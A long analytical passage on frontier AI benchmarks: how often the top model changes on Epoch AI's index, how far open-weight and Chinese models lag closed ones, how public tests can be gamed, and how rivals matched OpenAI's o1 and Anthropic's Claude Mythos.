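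GPT-6 Astra took first place in the autumn, followed by Claude Fable 5.2. That makes at least 19 changes of leader since GPT-4, or 20 if Fable 5.1 led for a time before GPT-6 Astra came out. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so it had led for 26 days by 5 December, assuming that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released later in November, did not score higher.

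### Changes of lead that no user could detect

Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference. In the data behind the July count, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 (interval 158.4 to 170.3) and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 (158.2 to 169.2). If the errors are independent, there is about a 52% chance that GPT-5.5 Pro was really ahead.

A gap of 0.29 points is also too small to notice. It would change the expected score by at most 1.5 percentage points on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, and by at most 0.6 on one as shallow as WeirdML. A user would have to give both models hundreds of tasks, and know which answers were right, to have a good chance of telling them apart.

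Refitting can reverse such a gap without any change to either model. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July that seven newly added benchmarks had begun to count toward the index. In the August table, GPT-5.5 Pro had gained 0.4 points and Fable 5 1.5, which put Fable 5 ahead. The August data show Fable 5 leading since 9 June, although it had never led in the July data.

A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, held first place in between. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that it led the ECI when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in late July. In the August table, GPT-5.6 Sol was fourth, 1.4 points behind Fable 5.

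These small differences affect which leads count as long. If Fable 5 had scored one point lower in August, GPT-5.5 Pro would still have been first early that month, after 101 days. That would have been the second-longest lead on record, ahead of o1's 98 days.

GPT-4's record also depends on small score differences. Claude 3 Opus, which took the lead from it, scored only 0.3 points higher, and OpenAI's earlier update, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 0.2 points lower. If the first version of GPT-4 Turbo had scored slightly higher, GPT-4 would have led for 317 days, measured to the January 2024 version in Epoch AI's table, or 237 days, measured to the November 2023 launch.

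One remedy is to recognise a new leader only when it is at least 95% likely to be better than the current one. Applied to the August scores and intervals, with errors treated as independent and roughly bell-shaped, this rule reduces the 17 changes of leader to six. GPT-4 then leads for 548 days, until o1-mini replaces it in September 2024, followed by o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. The median completed stay after GPT-4 more than doubles, to 107 days, whereas Epoch AI expected that counting only significant changes would lengthen several stays "moderately".

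The 95% rule favours whichever model is already in first place. GPT-5.4 Pro stays there into August, although GPT-5.5 Pro is 91% likely to be better and Fable 5 is 94% likely to be. With a 90% threshold, the leader would change eight times. GPT-4's time in first place is exceptionally long under either threshold, but the number of later changes depends heavily on the threshold.

### Model tenure and company tenure

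A company can end its own model's time at the top. OpenAI did so in eight of the 17 changes in the table, for example when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. Only nine changes moved the lead from one company to another:

| Company | Held the lead | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February to April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April to June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | 84 |
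| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | March to April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November to December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | from June 2026 | at least 54 |

OpenAI held first place for 80% of the time between GPT-4 losing the lead and Fable 5's release. The company's longest later period in first place lasted 216 days, 61% as long as its first, whereas o1 led for 98 days, only 28% as long as GPT-4. Judging by model tenure alone would therefore make OpenAI's position seem to have weakened far more than it did.

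The three ways of counting compare as follows:

| Rule | Changes up to August 2026 | First stay | Median completed stay since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score, by model | 17 | 352 days | 48 days |
| Any higher score, by company | 9 | 352 days | 78 days |
| At least 95% likely to be better, by model | 6 | 548 days | 107 days |

How long a lead lasts also depends on whether we count versions of a model separately. OpenAI's "Pro" models are versions that use more computing power, and two of them took the lead by less than half a point. If we count o3 and o3-pro as one model, it led for 113 days, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro together led for 103. Both leads would be longer than o1's, and GPT-4 would no longer be the last model to have led for at least 100 days.

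The August near-tie affects company tenure more than the model count. If Fable 5 had scored just below GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI would have held the lead without a break from December 2025 until at least early August, about 234 days.

### Why stays get shorter

The Decoder interprets the shorter stays in the lead as a sign that competition has become much fiercer. That may be right, but stays can shorten even if no company's advantage changes.

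Suppose several companies each release a model every 26 weeks, their releases are evenly spaced, and each new model is the best so far. With two companies, each model leads for 13 weeks. With four, it leads for six and a half. If the four companies release smaller updates twice as often, each model leads for just over three weeks, though the best available model improves at the same average pace.

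More generally, the average stay is the average step between leaders divided by the pace of progress:

average days in first place = 365 × (average step in points / points gained per year)

From Claude 3 Opus to Fable 5, the leading score rose by 36 points in 16 steps averaging 2.2 points each. It rose about 16 points a year over that period, so each lead lasted 52 days on average.

In data that Epoch AI extended back to the end of 2021, GPT-4 scored about 7 points above the previous best model, GPT-3.5, a much larger step than later leaders made. Epoch AI estimated the pace of progress at the time at 8.3 points a year. At that rate, the rest of the field would need about ten months to gain 7 points, close to the 352 days that GPT-4 led. At the later pace of 15.5 points a year, the same gain would take five and a half months. Faster progress alone would therefore have nearly halved GPT-4's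 time in the lead, and smaller steps account for the rest of the fall to seven weeks.

The steps have varied in size rather than shrinking steadily. Those in early 2024 were about one point each, o1-mini and o1 then gained more than 6 points each, and most steps since have been between 1 and 3 points. The 8-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 would be the largest step since GPT-4, unless refitting accounts for much of it.

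Leads have shortened only slightly since 2024, so most of the contrast in the headline finding comes from GPT-4's year in the lead. Models that took the lead in 2024 kept it for 65 days on average, compared with 45 days for those that took it in 2025 and 41 days for the first three of 2026.

An increase in the number of companies taking the lead cannot explain the faster turnover either. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led since March 2023, and no more than two of them took the lead in any one year up to August 2026. Competition from companies that never led may still have pushed these three to release models sooner, which a list of leaders would not show.

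GPT-4 may not be the first model to have led for a year. In the extended data, GPT-3.5 leads every other model from March 2022 until GPT-4's release 364 days later. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that earlier models led for so long, and GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 104 to 122. But if the estimate is right, year-long leads were normal before 2024, and OpenAI held first place for almost two years.

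### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI estimated the two rates of progress from the 17 models that set a new highest score between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 possible dates for that breakpoint, and kept the one with the smallest squared errors. The best date was 8 April 2024:

| Estimate | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
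| Pace before the breakpoint | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the breakpoint | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard criteria that penalise the extra parameters, and both favoured two lines. When it repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the data, one criterion favoured two lines about 90% of the time and the other about 80%. This is fair evidence that progress sped up, but Epoch AI did not test a curve that steepens gradually, which might fit just as well without any turning point in 2024.

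The acceleration and GPT-4's long lead also partly reflect the same flat year. In these data, the highest score rose by less than one point between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which gave GPT-4 its record time in the lead and lowered the estimated pace before April 2024. The slow early pace is therefore not an independent explanation of the long lead.

Reasoning models are another possible explanation for the change of pace. Epoch AI's later analysis fits a separate trend for them, which has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. The April breakpoint came five months before the first reasoning model, o1-mini, but this is weak evidence against them as the cause. The fitted lines have to meet, so they cannot represent a sudden jump, such as o1-mini's 6.6 points, and may show it as an earlier bend instead.

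### Models that the index leaves out

The index dates a lead from a model's release, but companies have models before they release them. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after it made o1 available to developers, and released o3 in April 2025. If the December version was as strong as the released one, OpenAI had a better model than o1 for 95 of the 98 days that o1 led, and a better model than Gemini 2.5 Pro for the 22 days that Google led.

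Some strong models never receive a public score. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without a general release, and Epoch AI's July data list an early version with no ECI score. OpenAI is credited with the lead for that whole spring, but public data don't show whether it had the strongest model.

Even a released model may be a restricted form of a stronger one. Anthropic describes Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as the same underlying model, with safeguards added to Fable so that anyone can use it. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1, older Claude models handled the requests flagged as unsafe and produced about 4% of the output. The score correctly reflects the capability available to the public, but it may understate the capability available to Anthropic.

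Unreleased models can therefore make a company's true lead longer or shorter than its public one. The company at the top of the index may already be behind a rival that is holding back its best model.

### Who led the other rankings

If a lead on the ECI reflects a clear advantage, the same model should also lead on other measures of capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day in February 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex leads by 1.2 points on the ECI. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Anthropic's model ranked first on that index, which combined ten tests, but Artificial Analysis had not yet finished testing GPT-5.3 Codex.

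The late July results make a better comparison because both organisations had tested all the main contenders. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 61, Claude Fable 5 a 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol a 59. Epoch AI ranked the three in reverse order, with GPT-5.6 Sol first, then Fable 5 at 161 and Opus 5 at 159. Both indices place the same models near the top but differ on which one is best.

Artificial Analysis also revises its scale. Opus 5's score had risen from 61 to 63 by 1 September, when Fable 5.1 took the lead with 66. Fable 5.2 led in November with 65 (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*), one point below Fable 5.1's September score. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second that month.

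Fable 5.2 led both indices in November, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's vote on everyday chat. A model can lead that vote even when another is clearly better at hard problems.

A user may not notice even a large lead on the indices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. O'Shei adds that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes a task to get its top score on Artificial Analysis's index, so someone who needs a quick answer may benefit little from the leading model.

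## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The three companies that have led the ECI since 2023 keep their best models closed. The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and recent estimates put them two to eight months behind. The lag matters for security as well as competition. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are public, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can get the same hacking ability without the same safeguards.

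### Counting back from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own service on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the model's lag behind closed models on the Progress Index, a capability scale from Artificial Analysis. An open-weight model's lag is the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public.

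Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December, when Raschka published the calculation, the lag had grown to 93 days. It grew only because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

This is a backward-looking lag. It grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July, and more than six months behind by the day before K3.1 Pro's release. The lag is therefore at its lowest on release day. If a follower released a model every 100 days, each 60 days behind on its first day, its average lag over all days would be about 110 days. The lag also depends on the starting point, and was only 52 days when counted from 23 October, when customers could first use K3.1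 Pro.

The 93 days are the time since the leaders reached 337. To match Claude Fable 5.2, which led on 3 December with 368, Kimi's successor has to gain another 31 points. None of these figures shows how long that will take, because it depends on Moonshot's future pace. At 10 points a month it would take about three months, and at 5 points a month about six.

The leaders' pace has been uneven, so it is a poor guide. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. The leaders took 84 days to get from Ergo's level to Kimi's, a gain of 14 points, and only 69 days to gain the next 31. If points on this scale are at all comparable, the leaders sped up after passing Kimi's level, and the 93-day figure doesn't reflect that.

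Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

### Why the scale has to stay the same

Artificial Analysis is better known for its Intelligence Index, but that index changes too often for this purpose. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of it, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out. Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5, and the scores moved:

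| Model | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

Artificial Analysis announced that the gap between open-weight and closed models had widened from 3 points to 12. The two figures were four days apart, which is too short for the models' relative ability to have shifted this much, so the change came from the different tests in the new version of the index. Tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the new version's weight. It also drops three tests, including GDPval-AA, on which Kimi ranked third.

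Comparisons over longer periods fail for the same reason. Claude Fable 5.1's score was 66 on 1 September but 53 by 23 October, so Fable 5.2's score of 65 in November was not a decline.

Raschka wanted to compare models from May 2024 to December 2026, which requires a common scale. Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability "on one continuous scale", and uses it for the price and speed charts in its *AI Trends*. A common scale prevents a change of version from looking like a change in the models, but not benchmark optimisation.

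### Why estimates range from two months to eight

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by about three months on average since 2023. In May 2026, it found a lag of four months for the year so far. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an estimate based on the Cyber ECI, a separate index of hacking ability.

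The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests Chinese models. In May, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). It published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July.

| Estimate | Follower | Scale | When the follower counts as level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, 2023 to 2025 | ECI | The difference is not statistically significant | 3.5 months |
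| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | Within 1 point | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Item response scale, five fields | Similar fitted ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI | Ahead in at least 5% of resamples of the data | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Item response scale, four fields | Similar fitted ability | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
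| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | Similar results | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | Same level as the earlier leaders | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | A closed model had scored at least as high | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

The measured lag depends heavily on how catching up is defined. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, scored 128.1 on the ECI. GPT-4o, released in May, scored 128.4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led at the time, scored 130.0. Epoch AI rated Llama on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. Counting from GPT-4o's release instead, as Raschka's rule requires, gives a lag of 71 days on the same ECI scores. Raschka found the same lag for Llama on the Progress Index.

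Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag in early 2026 would rise to six months if an open-weight model had to outscore a closed one to count as having caught up. This two-month increase, which comes only from changing the definition, is larger than the difference between Epoch AI's October and May estimates.

Much of the difference between the three-month lag for open-weight models and the seven-month lag for Chinese ones comes from which models are counted. Both estimates use the ECI and cover nearly the same years, but the Chinese one leaves out Llama, whose release had closed the gap, and has a stricter rule for ties. The distinction between open-weight and Chinese models matters less today because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out, so an estimate limited to American open-weight models would be nearly three times Kimi's lag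 of 64 days.

The measured lag depends on the capability scale, even for the same model and the same rule for calculating the lag. At release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index and about 144 days behind on the ECI, where the first leader to score at least as high was GPT-5.4 Pro in March.

Lags also vary by field. UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. UK AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

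A backward-looking lag can also be misleading for hacking. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

By July, Kimi K3, the next Chinese model after GLM-5.2, still trailed the best American models on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what code the target ran, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

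Epoch AI published its figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October, two months after Z.ai announced the model. If Epoch AI measured the lag up to October, part of it is time that passed after the announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro's figure rose from 64 days to 93 in the same way.

### Public tests and private ones

All of these estimates could be too low if open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do. Epoch AI gives this as a reason its four-month estimate may understate the gap, and cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks.

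CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most detailed evidence of the gap. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

CAISI combined the results with a Rasch model, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On this scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a margin of error just under 30. To rule out a faulty setup, CAISI reproduced the result DeepSeek reported on the science test GPQA Diamond.

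The individual scores show where the gap comes from:

| Test | Field | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Software engineering | Private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Public | 32% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | Public | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Public | 90% | 91% |
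| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% |

DeepSeek is 16 or 17 points behind on the two non-public tests, and level or ahead on the public science and mathematics tests. Benchmark optimisation would produce this pattern, but the mathematics test is nearly saturated, which leaves little room for any model to lead, and DeepSeek is also 14 points behind on the hacking test, which is public. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

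The type of task seems to be part of the explanation. In an earlier evaluation, in November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight well-known benchmarks and found a similar split. Kimi scored 93% on a mathematics contest, slightly above GPT-5's 92%, but 40% on the hacking test Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 74%. The Chinese models seem to do better on questions with a short answer than on long tasks that require tools, whether or not the test is public.

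A fairer check compares a public and a private test in the same field. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on two software tests: SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix reported problems in public code, and PortBench, in which they rewrite a program in another language. The table below converts the score differences into points on CAISI's scale. The conversion is rough, partly because PortBench gives credit for incomplete solutions.

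| GLM-5.2's deficit to | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 points | 278 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 138 points | 134 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 180 points | 300 points |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by nearly five times as much on the private test as on the public one, but it trails Claude Opus 4.8 by the same amount on both. So GPT-5.5 does unusually well on PortBench compared with other closed models, and tuning open-weight models to public tests doesn't fully explain the large gap with GPT-5.5. Still, GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, far below even Opus 4.6, which is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's statement that the model's coding ability lies roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

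Developers have less time to tune their models to newly written tests, and open-weight models lag further behind on these tests than on the ECI. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a test in which models reason about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs of half-built pieces. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months. The longer lag could reflect a weakness in vision.

The Intelligence Index's jump from 3 points to 12 is open to a similar doubt. Artificial Analysis made more of the index private and changed its mix of skills at the same time. Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model, also lost ground to Claude Opus 5.5.

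When *The Price of Intelligence* left out benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that their questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed (correlation 0.998). The gaps between models changed enough to alter the estimated fall in AI prices substantially. Even a high correlation across all the models can hide small changes in rank near the top, where moving one place can shift the estimated lag between open and closed models by weeks.

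The evidence as a whole suggests that public benchmarks make open-weight models look somewhat better than they are. It doesn't justify adding a fixed number of months to every estimate of their lag, because private tests differ from public ones in subject and length as well as secrecy.

### The developers' side

Independent testers have confirmed some of the developers' claims. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 65.7% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks. 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis got 67% in its own run, the highest score it had recorded for any model.

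Chinese models also win some votes on fresh requests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's comparisons of front-end coding, which covers the visible parts of websites. Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, can't have trained the model on requests that visitors had not yet written, but it could have tuned it to voters' tastes.

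Some evidence on hacking points the same way. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, used a set of long attack scenarios that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer. Irregular concludes that the distance "may be shrinking" on some such tasks. However, solving a first scenario is a low bar, and closed models may have moved well past it since. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

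Government tests may also put open-weight models at a disadvantage. UK AISI says that its setup probably underestimates them slightly, because it didn't tune its methods for each model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so it used the prompt. CAISI also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for its capability tests. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on, so an ordinary user would find a smaller gap, or none, on requests that the safeguards block.

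Price also affects the comparison. A full run of UK AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the same money would buy about 70 attempts with DeepSeek. Extra attempts help only with steps that a model can complete at least occasionally. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on both cost and performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

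Keeping PortBench private protects it from benchmark optimisation but also prevents outsiders from checking it. CAISI is also part of the US government, and US models are in the lead. UK AISI separately found that Chinese models trail on hacking, which makes it less likely that CAISI's results are an artefact of its own tests.

### Whether the gap has changed since 2024

On the ECI, the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly flat. Epoch AI estimated it at 3.5 months for 2023 to October 2025 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), and the later estimate of four months is well within that range. The average margin rose from 7 points to 8, which is also within the noise. The gap appears to narrow if measured from May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 had only just caught up with GPT-4 after 14 months, and to widen if measured from that summer, when Llama 3.1 405B had closed the gap.

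Chinese models have gained on American ones on the same index. The gap was 14 months in May 2024 and averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025. scaling01 calculated that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones shows no steady trend on the Progress Index. At release, Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days (July 2024), DeepSeek-R1 by 130 (January 2025), Kimi K3 by 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64. The latest lag is the shortest, but four selected models are too few to establish that the gap is narrowing.

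The gap has narrowed most clearly on UK AISI's hacking tests, where open-weight models trailed by 6 to 10 months among models released between January and September 2025, and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. The Cyber ECI has only one estimate, from October, so it can't show a trend. CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2. But the July assessment dropped the abstract reasoning test, on which DeepSeek had been 17 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, so part of the fall may come from the change of tests.

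News reports often give the gap as a percentage, and these figures have fallen fastest. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3%. But a percentage gap can shrink merely because scores are nearing the test's maximum. A follower that scores 50 against a leader's 60 is 17% behind, and one that scores 90 against 95 is only 5% behind. Yet the leader's odds of solving a task are 1.5 times the follower's in the first case and 2.1 times in the second.

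The trend may also reverse. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Nine months would be longer than any recent estimate in the table, including CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

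## How rivals matched two advances: reasoning models and Claude Mythos

An average lag reveals little about how rivals match a particular advance. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight rival four months later. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and OpenAI released a model with similar test results 16 days later. DeepSeek had time to learn from o1, but OpenAI is very unlikely to have trained its model in response to Mythos in only 16 days.

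### What OpenAI revealed about o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and published results for the full model. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it had improved o1's chain of thought (the working it writes before its final answer) with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. On AIME 2024, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems, o1-preview 45% and o1 74%.

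OpenAI didn't publish the algorithm or training problems. It showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, partly for "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. By DeepSeek's figures, which DeepLearning.AI reported in *Reasoning Revealed*, the model beat o1-preview on three of six tests. One of those wins is doubtful. DeepSeek scored its model at 1450 on the programming contest site Codeforces and o1-preview at 1428, but OpenAI had measured o1-preview at 1258. The two scores for o1-preview differ by 170 points, nearly eight times DeepSeek's 22-point lead.

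The full model, DeepSeek-R1, followed on 20 January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they trained it. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only learned to continue text, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded each answer for a correct result and for following the required format, then compared it with the other 15:

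advantage = (answer's reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. The usual method needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt is going, but comparing answers within a group makes that second model unnecessary.

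DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, without showing it how to reason at length. During training, its answers grew longer, it began to check its own work, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, retrained the base model on them and 200,000 other examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

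DeepSeek released the weights along with this method. The first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper also describes two approaches that failed: rewarding each reasoning step separately, and searching through possible continuations as game-playing programs do. OpenAI never published its method, so nobody outside the company can tell how closely DeepSeek's resembles it.

### Where R1 was level with o1

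DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December:

| Test | What it measures | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
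| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 was about level with o1 in contest mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers during training. It was clearly behind in factual recall, which reinforcement learning on mathematics problems probably wouldn't improve much. DeepSeek couldn't easily use o1 from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from official reports instead of running both models the same way. On AIME 2025, a contest held after R1's training, R1 solved 11.3 of 15 problems and o1 solved 12.0.

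When R1 matched o1 depends on the test. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put R1 12.1 points behind o1 on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. By that measure, an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025. By then, Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken first place on the ECI from o1, which had held it for just over three months.

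The starting date matters too. R1 came 130 days after o1-preview, but only 34 days after the version of o1 in DeepSeek's table.

### Who matched Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure widely used software. The programme had about 50 partners at first, and Anthropic added about 150 in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability.

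OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A week later UK AISI published results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on its 32-step simulated attack. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack, did so in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-5.5 did better on a set of shorter hacking tasks.

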